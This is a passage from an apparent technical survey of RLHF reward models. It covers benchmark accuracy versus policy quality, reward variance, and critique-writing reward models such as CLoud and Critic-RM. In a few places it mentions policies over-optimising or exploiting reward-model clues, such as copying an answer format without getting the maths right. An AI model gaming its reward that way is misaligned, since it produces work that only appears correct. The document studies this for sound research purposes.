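The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2 points. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5 on the benchmark, while the most accurate reward model produced a policy that scored 59.8, slightly below the group's average. The correlation between benchmark score and policy score is about −0.3 for PPO and 0.7 for best-of-16. Differences of a point may be noise, so the negative sign for PPO means little, but a developer would have gained nothing by picking the most accurate reward model. Malik and colleagues note that Ivison and colleagues found much the same in 2024.

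The result for each reward model comes from the best policy checkpoint in its run, which may have hidden some differences. A policy that peaked and then collapsed counts the same as one that stayed at that peak, so over-optimisation would barely show. The results suggest that decent reward models lead to similar peaks on these tasks, but they don't show which ones let a policy train for longer without collapsing.

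The reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking from 16 samples, but PPO with them barely improved on the starting policy. A difference in pretraining cannot explain this, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 both descend from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Lowering the KL penalty to 0.0325 did not close the gap. Training the reward model on unfamiliar prompts also hurt, though less.

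Malik and colleagues do not establish why the mismatch matters. One clue comes from their scoring of responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, which showed that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on. In best-of-16, every candidate comes from the Tulu policy, so a preference for Llama's style can do little damage. PPO could move the policy much further towards that style. The measured preference was small, however, and may not be the whole explanation. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

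Across 113 reward models, the benchmark's average score correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the responses that best-of-N selected.

### Policy regret

A study in which reward models differed only in label noise found a somewhat stronger link between accuracy and PPO results. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the damage with policy regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best true reward attainable at the same KL divergence, as a share of the range between the best and worst attainable. Nobody can compute that optimum for a language model. They therefore trained another policy directly on the gold evaluator, with the same settings, and calculated

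(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π_gold) − J(π₀))

where J is the average gold reward, π₀ the starting policy, π the policy trained on the proxy, and π_gold the one trained on the gold evaluator. If these policies score 1.0, 2.5 and 3.0 respectively, the ratio is 0.75, so using the proxy has cost a quarter of the possible gain.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served as the gold evaluator for the other nine, giving 90 proxy-gold pairs. The policy was also Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained using PPO without a KL penalty. They measured the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench's responses and tested the policies on its prompts.

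The rank correlation between accuracy and the ratio above was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO (1 would mean identical orderings). Under PPO, the policy trained on the most accurate proxy had an average reciprocal rank (one divided by its rank among the other policies) of 0.52, about what it would be if that policy always came second. Accuracy was therefore informative about the trained policy, but proxies of similar accuracy often led to quite different policies.

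Random label flips may also make accuracy look like a better guide than it is. Take the case of independent, normally distributed noise from the previous section, and let σ_r and σ be the standard deviations of the true reward and the noise. Then

accuracy = ½ + arctan(σ_r/σ)/π

true reward gained per point of proxy reward = σ_r²/(σ_r² + σ²)

Accuracy and the true reward gained per point of proxy reward both depend only on the ratio of the two standard deviations, so the first determines the second exactly. Each point of proxy reward yields about 0.1 points of true reward at 60% accuracy, 0.5 at 75% and about 0.9 at 90%.

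The actual results did not follow this curve closely, even with best-of-N. When Wen and colleagues used the reward model with no flipped labels as the gold evaluator, the gold score hardly fell as optimisation went on, but when they used the one with 15% flipped, it fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. Some errors must have depended on the kind of response, and two reward models with the same number of errors can make them on very different responses.

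### Tests that predict the policy better

If it matters where a reward model makes errors, its test set should concentrate on responses that the policy will learn to write. Wen and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt, ranked them with the gold evaluator and built test sets from pairs at different ranks. For best-of-N, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the better response came from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from the bottom. For PPO, it predicted the outcome best when the better response ranked high and the worse one came from the middle. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to how strongly each method optimises. PPO shifts the policy towards responses near the top of the ranking, so the reward model must rank those correctly, and its ability to spot terrible answers soon stops mattering.

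Sampling test responses from the policy's own starting model raised the rank correlation under PPO from 0.61 to 0.65, which is within the margin of error, and lowered it under best-of-N from 0.75 to 0.64. A reward model's accuracy on the policy's outputs may still matter, since PPO soon moves the policy away from its starting distribution.

Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation under PPO from 0.64 to 0.67. But ranking five responses takes more comparisons, and when Wen and colleagues held the number of comparisons fixed, the extra responses brought no significant benefit for PPO.

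Matching the test prompts to the task helped predict policy quality only under best-of-N, where the reward model's accuracy on maths prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with policy quality on maths prompts. Under PPO the correlation was 0.15, and accuracy on safety prompts predicted maths quality better, at 0.31. PPO trains one policy on all the prompts, so a reward model's mistakes on one subject can affect the policy's answers on another. Rewriting the test prompts also steadily weakened the correlation under PPO, but had less effect under best-of-N.

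Preference Proxy Evaluations (Frick and colleagues, 2024) instead takes its test pairs from the kinds of evaluation that developers will later apply to the policy. As Malik and colleagues describe it, one half uses people's votes from a public chatbot-comparison site, and the other uses correct and incorrect answers to five established benchmarks in subjects such as maths, science and coding. Malik and colleagues object that reusing benchmark questions risks contamination, since a reward model may do well on questions it has already seen. They therefore built RewardBench 2 mostly from unpublished prompts.

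Neither approach solved the problem in their PPO runs. Among the nine well-matched reward models, the correlation between the PPO policy's score and the score on Frick and colleagues' test was about 0.1 for the half based on votes and −0.4 for the half based on correctness. The Llama-based reward models that failed under PPO also scored high on both halves. This happened because the test evaluates a reward model without reference to a policy, and these models might have worked well for a Llama policy.

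### The accuracy paradox

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5 language model, the largest with about 770 million parameters, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. The reward models were built on Longformer, a 2020 model for long texts, and each judged relevance, factuality or completeness. They trained these for between two and several thousand steps, which gave accuracies from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality, and 44% to 70% for completeness. They stopped PPO when the KL divergence passed a threshold. They report that reward models in the middle of the accuracy range gave the best results for all three tasks and all three policy sizes.

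The evaluators that judged the policies had accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, only about a point above the best reward model for each task. An evaluator that misjudges three cases in ten gives a noisy measure of a policy's quality. Chen and colleagues also compared many combinations of reward model and training length and picked the best. With so many noisy results, the top one would probably come from a reward model other than the most accurate, even if accuracy made no difference.

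Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models had overfitted. But the accuracies were measured on test data, where ordinary overfitting would have lowered them. The reward models could still have done worse on the policy's new responses, a possibility the paper leaves for future work. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge using one dataset, small policies and one reward-model architecture. Their results fit the view that the most accurate reward model is not always the best one for training a policy. They are weak evidence that accuracy itself does harm, and the flat results for Tulu 3, a policy more than ten times larger, do not support that conclusion.

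### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can teach slowly

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue mathematically that low reward variance slows policy-gradient methods such as PPO, RLOO and GRPO, no matter how accurately the reward model ranks the responses.

The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable number, θ, for each possible response to a prompt, which it converts into probabilities with the softmax function. The effect of each θ on the average score is

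∂E_π[r]/∂θ_y = π(y)·(r(y) − r̄)

where r̄ is the average score under the current policy. A response gets a strong push only if it is both fairly likely and scored well above or below average. The list of all these pushes is the gradient, and its length is the square root of the sum of π(y)²(r(y) − r̄)². Because π(y)² is never more than π(y), the length can't exceed the square root of the reward variance. Small variance therefore means a small gradient. The KL penalty adds nothing at the start of training, when the policy and the reference policy are identical.

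A small gradient could in principle grow quickly once training began. Razin and colleagues prove that it does not. When reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the objective is flat around the starting point and not just at it. For ordinary language models, they show that the time needed for a given rise in reward is at least proportional to

(average reward variance under the starting policy)^(−1/3)

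Dividing the variance by 1,000 thus multiplies this minimum time by ten. The result applies to both true and proxy reward, since neither can change much if the policy barely moves. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples.

In the invented example below, two reward models rank four responses in the same, correct order. Both use the full range from −1 to 1, so they don't differ simply in scale. The wide model's scores equal the true reward.

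| Response | Policy probability | Wide model's score | Narrow model's score | Push on θ, wide | Push on θ, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | almost 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague answer | 0.60 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.150 | −0.0150 |
| Correct answer | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.95 | +0.075 | +0.0075 |
| Correct answer with explanation | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | +0.075 | +0.0075 |
| *Reward variance* | | 0.1125 | 0.0011 | | |

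Almost all of the narrow model's reward range lies between gibberish and the vague answer, but the policy never writes gibberish. The narrow model's reward variance is a hundredth of the wide model's, and the policy gradient is a tenth as large. One gradient step of size 1 raises the probability of the explained answer from 10% to 11.4% with the wide model and to 10.1% with the narrow one.

Without a KL penalty, the policy would follow the same path under the narrow model as under the wide one, but ten times more slowly. With a penalty, the optimal policy also differs between the two models. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy from the previous section gives the explained answer more than 99.9% of the probability under the wide model but only 34% under the narrow one. For best-of-N, by contrast, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

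A much less accurate reward model can train a policy faster than the narrow one. Suppose it gives the explained answer 1 but ranks the rest backwards, with gibberish at −0.8, the vague answer at −0.9 and the correct answer at −1. It gets half of the six pairs wrong, but the same gradient step raises the explained answer's probability to 12.6% and adds about seven times as much true reward as with the narrow model. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for policies with one parameter per response. For any starting policy, training is arbitrarily slow with some perfectly accurate reward model, but can be fast with one that gets almost every pair wrong, provided it singles out one good response. They also prove that the starting policy can determine which of two reward models is better, because a reward model that separates the likely responses of one policy may give nearly equal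 scores to those of another.

Multiplying every score by ten raises the variance, but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling did not change their results. They argue that when the true gradient is tiny, an estimate from a few samples may be mostly noise, which rescaling amplifies along with the signal. GRPO rescales automatically when it divides by the group's standard deviation. In the example above, this would remove the difference between the two models, because the narrow model's small gaps are exactly proportional to the true ones. A real reward model's small gaps are more likely to contain errors, which division would enlarge. Razin and colleagues suggest training reward models to leave larger margins between responses, or sampling more responses per prompt, but how best to raise the variance remains an open question.

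### Testing reward variance with RLOO

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using RLOO instead of PPO to save computation. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold evaluator. Their data came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with responses from many language models. They relabelled four fifths of it with ArmoRM to train the proxy reward models and used the remaining prompts to train the policy.

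Five proxy reward models differed in how many of their training prompts came with responses from the starting policy instead of UltraFeedback's own. Another reward model used the gold evaluator's scores, squeezed closer together without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had low variance. All the scores were normalised to a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
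|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold evaluator | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold evaluator, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward model raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did, because its rewards had lower variance. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy even beat training on the gold evaluator. With longer training, true reward under the proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, because they were less accurate. The more accurate reward models also tended to produce policies with a smaller KL divergence for the same true reward.

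After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in proxy reward and 0.83 with the rise in true reward. Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses correlated at −0.51 with the rise in true reward. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the rise in true reward, at 0.94.

These correlations rest on only six reward models, including the squeezed one, which Razin and colleagues designed to separate accuracy from variance. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rank the five ordinary proxies in the same order, so either could explain the proxies' success. The squeezed model does show that variance matters independently of accuracy, but nobody would build such a reward model in practice. The experiment provides less evidence about how often low variance, rather than poor accuracy on the policy's responses, limits real training runs.

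A further experiment used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The best reward model for raising true reward differed between starting policies, as the theory predicts. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but because it was inaccurate, true reward did not rise accordingly.

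### Larger reward models

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia trained reasoning models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, beginning their reinforcement learning with RLHF. The team used GRPO with no KL penalty, which leaves the reward model as the main protection against over-optimisation. They trained reward models of four sizes by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 82,000 preference pairs. RewardBench accuracy rose with size, from 92.0% at 7 billion parameters to 93.2% at 14 billion, 93.6% at 32 billion and 95.2% at 72 billion.

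These gains look modest, but Wang and colleagues report that size also affected the kind of errors the reward models made. The smaller models' scores depended more on a response's style than on its overall quality. Policies trained on them lost more of their Arena-Hard score when the evaluation corrected for style. The larger reward models also generalized better to responses unlike their training data, which made training more stable. Wang and colleagues chose the 72-billion-parameter model.

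Wang and colleagues found RewardBench useful only for ruling out bad reward models. Models with low scores usually led to poorly aligned policies, but the highest-scoring one did not necessarily lead to the best policy. This agrees with the PPO results for Tulu 3, despite the different optimiser and much larger reward models. Wang and colleagues attribute the mismatch between scores and policy quality to both the benchmark and the randomness of RLHF.

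Prompts outside the reward model's training distribution caused more trouble than in the Tulu 3 runs, often making training unstable or causing it to collapse. The RLHF prompts were therefore taken from the reward model's own preference data. Maths and competitive programming prompts were also removed, because the reward model was less reliable than automatic checks in those areas. Leaving the maths prompts in had lowered the policy's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by 2%.

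RLHF made the policies less verbose and repetitive, and shortened their reasoning on simple questions, partly because responses were limited to 12,000 tokens. When a policy didn't finish its reasoning within that limit, the reward model scored the unfinished text, usually very low. Wang and colleagues credit the shorter responses with improving maths and coding as well, because the policy could fit more useful reasoning within the limit.

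Over the whole training pipeline, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 70.0 to 87.9 on Arena-Hard and from 72.8 to 80.1 on AIME 2025. The 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 76.9 to 89.5 on Arena-Hard and from 81.1 to 83.3 on AIME 2025. But four more stages of reinforcement learning followed RLHF, including one devoted to maths, so these gains don't measure the reward model's contribution.

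### What predicted policy quality besides accuracy

The best-supported predictor of a good policy under PPO is a match between the reward model and the policy in both base model and training prompts, as Malik and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues' trouble with unfamiliar prompts under GRPO is consistent with this. The evidence for reward variance comes mainly from Razin and colleagues' RLOO runs, where combining it with accuracy worked better than using either alone. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy at telling excellent responses from middling ones predicted PPO results better than accuracy on other pairs, though only for reward models that differed in label noise. In Nvidia's GRPO runs, reward models that were less influenced by stylistic features trained better policies, but they were also larger and more accurate.

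Evaluating a reward model on its own cannot measure its match with the policy or its reward variance, because both depend on which policy it will train. A developer can at least measure reward variance easily before training, by sampling several responses per prompt from the starting policy and scoring them. However, the variance will change as the policy does, and a wide spread of scores is useful only if the better responses score higher.

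## Does writing a critique before scoring make a reward model more accurate?

In tests from 2024 and 2025, reward models that scored a response together with a written critique usually ranked more pairs correctly than scalar models trained on the same preferences. The advantage ranged from about one percentage point to more than eleven, and was small when the starting model had already been trained on preferences. Poor critiques lowered accuracy. The designs differ mainly in who writes the critiques and which ones the scoring layer is trained on.

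### Critiques from a second model

The simplest design keeps the scalar reward model and adds a critique to its input. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) asked a separate language model for a short paragraph on each response's helpfulness and correctness. They placed this critique after the response and trained the reward model on the combined text with a version of the Bradley-Terry loss. At test time, the same language model critiqued the test responses. It received one response at a time, so it could not state which response in a pair was better.

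Some models wrote better critiques than others. When critiquing a list of uses for a paperclip, LLaMA 2 7B Chat wrote that the list was too general, while GPT-4 Turbo named missing uses, such as ejecting a phone's SIM card.

Ye and colleagues trained reward models on 5,000 human-labelled pairs, using six critics and three starting models. Two were base models, which have only had pretraining. The third, Cohere's Command R, had already had preference training. The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over its four categories.

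| Critic | LLaMA 2 7B (base) | Command 35B (base) | Command R 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 56.5 | 69.5 |
| LLaMA 2 7B Chat | 47.0 | 57.3 | 61.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 53.9 | 57.6 | 61.9 |
| Command R | 51.6 | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| LLaMA 2 70B Chat | 52.9 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| Command R+ | 54.7 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.0 | 68.0 | 70.4 |

GPT-4 Turbo's critiques added 8 and 11.5 points to the reward models built on base models, but only 1 point to the one built on Command R. The paper's text gives the first two gains as 16 and 14 points, but its category scores do not support those figures. Every other critic made the Command R reward model worse, by 4 to 8 points. Ye and colleagues suggest that Command R's earlier training had already taught it to judge responses, which would explain a small gain but not a loss. The reward model may have learned to rely on critiques that were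 less reliable than its own judgement.

The paper claims that one pair with good critiques can improve a reward model's accuracy as much as 40 pairs without them. With Command as the base model, training on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques gave higher accuracy than training on 200,000 pairs without critiques. Weaker critics gave smaller gains. With critiques from Command R+, 5,000 pairs matched about 90,000 plain ones, a ratio of 18, and with critiques from Command R or LLaMA 2 70B Chat they matched about 62,000, a ratio of 12. Command R+ critiques helped less as the dataset grew, and at around 200,000 pairs the reward models with and without critiques were about equally accurate.

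This ratio makes critiques seem like extra training data, but the reward model also receives a new critique of every test response, so much of its accuracy may come from GPT-4 Turbo's judgement at test time. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same version of GPT-4 Turbo scores 86.0% on RewardBench when it compares the two responses directly. The best reward model using GPT-4 Turbo's critiques scored 70.4%. Seeing both responses at once makes the comparison easier, but a developer who could pay for GPT-4 Turbo's critiques would probably have got better labels by using it to choose between the responses.

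Ye and colleagues asked a critic, Command R+, to score each test response from 0 to 10. It got only 39% of pairs right on average, well below the reward models that read its critiques. But the researchers counted ties as errors, and ties account for many of its failures on reasoning pairs, where it got 7% right. When it wrote a critique before scoring, it produced fewer ties and got 37% of the reasoning pairs right.

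### Training the scoring layer on its own critiques

A reward model that depends on a second, larger model takes a lot of compute to run on every response in a PPO run. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, therefore built the critic into the reward model. Their design, CLoud, keeps the language model's original output layer, which predicts the next token, and adds a scoring layer. The model first writes a critique of the response, and the scoring layer then computes a score from the prompt, the response and the critique.

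Training has three steps. The model first learns to imitate critiques written by a much larger model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It then writes its own critiques of all the responses in the dataset, and these replace the larger model's. Finally, both output layers and the network beneath them train together on the new dataset, minimising

−log σ(r(x, y⁺, c⁺) − r(x, y⁻, c⁻)) − λ[log p(c⁺|x, y⁺) + log p(c⁻|x, y⁻)]

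Here c⁺ and c⁻ are the model's own critiques of the chosen and rejected responses, and p(c|x, y) is the probability the model assigns to critique c. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss with critiques added. The second preserves the model's ability to write critiques and is also meant to prevent overfitting to the scoring task. Ankner and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.75 to 1.25, and found that 1.25 worked best for their 8-billion-parameter model and 0.75 for their 70-billion-parameter model.

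"Critique-out-Loud Reward Models" compares CLoud models, which write a critique before scoring, with scalar reward models built on the same Llama 3 base models and trained on the same preferences. CLoud's average accuracy on RewardBench was 4.65 percentage points higher at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points higher at 70 billion. On chat and safety, the smaller CLoud model beat the larger scalar one.

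These gains depended on the second training step. When Ankner and colleagues trained the scoring layer on the 405B model's critiques instead, accuracy dropped by 5.60 points for the smaller model and 3.03 for the larger. This left the smaller model about a point less accurate than a scalar model with no critiques.

The scoring layer had probably learned to rely too heavily on critiques, because the ones it was trained on were better than the ones it would later receive. For example, if the large model always points out a wrong multiplication, the scoring layer learns that a critique with no complaint about the arithmetic means the answer is sound. A smaller critic often misses the mistake, so the wrong answer gets a high score. Training on the model's own critiques teaches the scoring layer how reliable they are.

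One of the paper's examples shows how weak those critiques can be. The problem is to find the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal, and the correct answer is −2. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote a critique of about 350 words on a solution that gave −1. Most of the critique was about missing explanations, and it wrongly confirmed −1 as the only valid answer. The reward model still scored the correct solution higher, at 0.0027 compared with −0.0149.

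### Selecting critiques with the human label

CLoud learns from a stronger model, so it doesn't help a developer whose own model is already the strongest available. Yu and colleagues designed Critic-RM to work without a stronger model. The same model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, writes the critiques, helps to select them and becomes the reward model.

They treat the critique as a latent variable, meaning an unobserved step between the response and the preference. The probability that people prefer y⁺ is then an average over all possible critiques z⁺ and z⁻ of the two responses:

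P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = Σ p*(z⁺|x, y⁺) · p*(z⁻|x, y⁻) · P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | z⁺, z⁻)

where p* is the distribution of critiques from an ideal critic. Suppose that critiques catch the worse response's error 60% of the time. The reward model then favours the better response with probability 90%, but with probability 50% when they miss it. Overall, it favours the better response with probability 74%. Catching the error more often would raise this figure, and so would making better use of the critiques that catch it.

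It is infeasible to sum over every possible critique, so Yu and colleagues use an upper bound on the loss. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of an average probability is never more than the average of the losses (0.30 and 0.34 in the example). The bound is the sum of the preference loss given the critiques and the KL divergence between the model's critiques and the ideal ones. Since the ideal critiques are unknown, Yu and colleagues substitute a selected set of the model's own. They also reverse the direction of the KL divergence, which turns that term into ordinary next-token training on the selected critiques. After that change the sum is no longer strictly an upper bound, so the derivation is more a motivation for the method than a justification.

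To build the set, the model writes ten critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10. Yu and colleagues discard a pair if the chosen response's average score is not higher than the rejected one's. They then refine the remaining critiques in one of two ways. In the first, the model reads the ten critiques in several shuffled orders and summarises them, which keeps the points most of them share and tends to remove isolated mistakes. In the second, the model rates each critique from 1 to 10, and Yu and colleagues keep only the best two.

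The filter checks the critiques against the human label, so nobody has to read them. It probably removes some mislabelled pairs, which is useful when labellers disagree as often as InstructGPT's did. But it also removes pairs where the label is right and the critic is wrong. If none of the critiques identify a study as invented, the critic's scores will favour the fluent answer that cites it, and the filter will discard the pair that could have corrected the mistake. Even so, accuracy was lower without the filter, particularly on RewardBench's harder chat pairs.

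There is also a conflict over how long to train. Critique writing benefits from seeing several critiques of each response, while reward models tend to overfit after one pass through the data. Critic-RM minimises

λ(t) · (critique loss) + (1 − λ(t)) · (preference loss)

λ stays at 1 for the first of two epochs, so the model learns only to write critiques. λ then falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 during the second epoch, so the preference loss comes to dominate. Keeping λ constant or reversing the order gave lower accuracy.

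### A comparison on the same data

Yu and colleagues retrained the earlier designs with their own preference data and starting model. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the overall score when the reward model averages its scores over 32 critiques of each response.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall | With 32 critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
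| Scalar | 98.3 | 74.5 | 83.8 | 88.0 | 86.4 | |
| Scalar reading a separate model's critiques | 97.6 | 76.8 | 86.3 | 88.5 | 87.3 | |
| CLoud | 98.0 | 75.6 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.5 |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 98.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| Critic-RM, top-rated critiques | 97.5 | 79.6 | 94.1 | 90.6 | 90.5 | 91.0 |

(The scalar model's category scores average 86.2, slightly below the overall score that the paper reports.)

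Yu and colleagues report that Critic-RM outperforms the scalar model by 3.7% to 4.7%. These are relative gains, equal to 3.2 and 4.1 percentage points.

CLoud beats the scalar model by only 1.2 points here, compared with 5.84 in its own paper at the same size. One likely reason is that Ankner and colleagues started with base models, while Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had already had preference training, as had the Command R model that gained so little from critiques. The training data also differed.

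Most of Critic-RM's gain comes from safety, where it beats the scalar model by more than 10 points. In reasoning it gains only 0.9 or 2.6 points, and CLoud does slightly worse than the scalar model. This is surprising if critiques help mainly by letting the reward model work through a problem. The critic's instructions may partly explain the result. They differ by subject, and those for safety include the rule that a good answer refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones. RewardBench's safety pairs test exactly this rule, which the scalar model has to infer from its training pairs.

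A separate check on the maths pairs gives better evidence that critiques change what the score depends on. In most of these pairs, a person wrote the correct solution and GPT-4 wrote the wrong one, and the two mark their final answers differently. Yu and colleagues rewrote the wrong solutions in the same format as the correct ones. The scalar model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.9%, so it had been using the format as a clue. Critic-RM's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. A policy trained with PPO could exploit such a clue by copying the format without getting the maths right.

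Critic-RM also did better on data unlike its training pairs. On CrossEval, a set of 1,181 pairs that includes tasks combining skills such as coding and reasoning, the scalar model averaged 70.1%, CLoud 72.0%, and the two versions of Critic-RM 73.0% and 74.7%.

The absolute scores are now dated, because the leading models on RewardBench already averaged about 94% by October 2024. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train generative reward models, rewarding critiques that lead to the right verdict.

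### Human notes as critiques

In one test, a reward model learned more from human annotators' notes after GPT-4o had expanded them into fuller critiques. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model for answers about images and videos, using annotators' brief written explanations of their scores and rankings. On a test set of 170 pairs, the model ranked 75% correctly without critique training and 79% when trained to write critiques like the annotators' notes. Accuracy reached 85% when it was trained on GPT-4o's expanded versions, which were written under instructions not to add speculation.

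The difference between 79% and 85% is only about ten pairs, so the exact gain is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues blame the notes' brevity and conversational style, not their accuracy. A model trained on terse notes presumably writes terse critiques, which give the scoring layer little information. Human authorship does not seem to be the problem, since Ye and colleagues got slightly higher accuracy with a small number of human-written critiques than with GPT-4 Turbo's in early experiments.

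When Zhang and colleagues replaced the reward model's critiques with the human notes at test time, accuracy reached 93%. This suggests that about half of the remaining errors came from the critiques, but it probably overstates what better critiques could achieve. The annotators who wrote the notes also ranked the responses, so their notes partly reveal the right answer. Zhang and colleagues also trained the scoring layer on the reference critiques, the practice that reduced CLoud's accuracy, so the reward model may have relied too heavily on its own critiques at test time.

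### Averaging over several critiques

Averaging the scores from several critiques of a response raised accuracy slightly in two studies and lowered it in a third. Averaging is meant to help because one critique may catch an error that another misses. Ankner and colleagues averaged over up to 16 critiques, and accuracy improved only on reasoning pairs, by at most 0.70 points for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger. For the smaller model, only solutions of one or two sentences benefited consistently. On longer solutions, accuracy declined once the number of critiques passed eight. With 32 critiques, Yu and colleagues gained between 0.5 and 0.9 points overall, mostly in reasoning and safety. Zhang and colleagues found that averaging lowered accuracy, and they attribute this to the occasional inaccurate critique.

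An invented example shows how averaging scores over several critiques can help or hurt. Suppose a correct answer always scores 0.5, while a flawed answer scores −1 when the critique catches the flaw and 1 when it does not. If critiques catch the flaw 30% of the time, a single critique ranks the pair correctly 30% of the time. But the flawed answer's average score is 0.4, so averaging over enough critiques ranks the pair correctly almost every time. If critiques catch the flaw only 20% of the time, the flawed answer's average is 0.6, and averaging over enough critiques ranks the pair incorrectly almost every time. This may have happened with long solutions because their flaws are harder to find.

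Averaging cannot remove errors that most of the critiques share, and here all the critiques come from a single model. Ensembles whose members share a pretrained network have the same limitation.

### What a critique costs

A scalar reward model needs only one pass through the network to score a response, but writing a critique takes a pass for every token. The critiques in CLoud's published examples run to a few hundred words, sometimes longer than the response itself. The critics in Ye and colleagues' design wrote only a short paragraph, but most were separate models at least as large as the reward model.

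The PPO run described by Huang and colleagues used a million summaries of up to 53 tokens each. If the reward model wrote a 400-token critique of each summary, it would generate 400 million tokens, while the policy generates at most 53 million. Averaging over 32 critiques per summary would take 12.8 billion tokens and raise accuracy by less than a point. The proportion of extra text is smaller for long responses. A 400-token critique of a 1,000-token answer adds 40% to the text generated. Yu and colleagues list the longer scoring time as a limitation of Critic-RM but do not measure it.

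### From ranking pairs to choosing responses

Ankner et al. and Yu et al. both tested whether their reward models led to better responses, but they used best-of-N, not PPO. For CLoud, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each Arena-Hard prompt, and the reward model picked one. Llama 3.1 405B then compared that response with one from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Using CLoud instead of a scalar reward model raised the win rate by 1.84 percentage points with the 8B reward model and 0.89 with the 70B one.

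The gains in win rate are much smaller than the gains in accuracy, though the two measures are not directly comparable. The larger model gained more in accuracy but less in win rate, so accuracy on RewardBench did not predict which reward model would benefit more. Training the scoring layer on the 405B model's critiques lowered the win rate by 3.31 and 1.56 points, which would put CLoud below the scalar model at both sizes. Averaging over 16 critiques made no difference to the win rate.

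The 405B model also labelled the training pairs and wrote the original critiques. The win rate therefore measures how well each reward model reproduces the 405B model's preferences, and any bias the two models share counts as quality.

Yu and colleagues ran best-of-16 on MT-Bench with policies of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Both versions of Critic-RM picked better responses than the scalar model and CLoud did. However, the scores appear only in a chart, and all are within about one point of each other on MT-Bench's ten-point scale.

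PPO could respond to these reward models quite differently, because it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. In the reciprocal example, CLoud's scores for the correct and incorrect solutions differ by less than 0.02, which under the Bradley-Terry model means a 50.4% chance that the correct one is better. Best-of-N would still pick the correct solution, but PPO without rescaling would barely favor it. CLoud's scores differ by 0.04 in the paper's chat example, though two examples are weak evidence of its usual spread.

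Accuracy gains of one to six points are also weak evidence that the PPO policy will improve, since much larger differences between reward models hardly mattered in the Tulu 3 experiments. Critic-RM's result on the reformatted maths pairs is stronger evidence, because a policy has less to exploit when the reward model relies less on format.

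## Does the critique have to be right for the verdict to be reliable?

A reward model can pick the better of two responses for a bad reason, and this doesn't lower its accuracy on a fixed test set. Studies from 2026 found that many reward models gave unsound reasons for between a fifth and three fifths of their correct verdicts. Rewarding sound reasons during training usually made verdicts on unfamiliar pairs a few percentage points more accurate, and policies trained on those verdicts tended to improve too. But one method's gain nearly vanished when another group repeated it.

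### From a score to a written verdict

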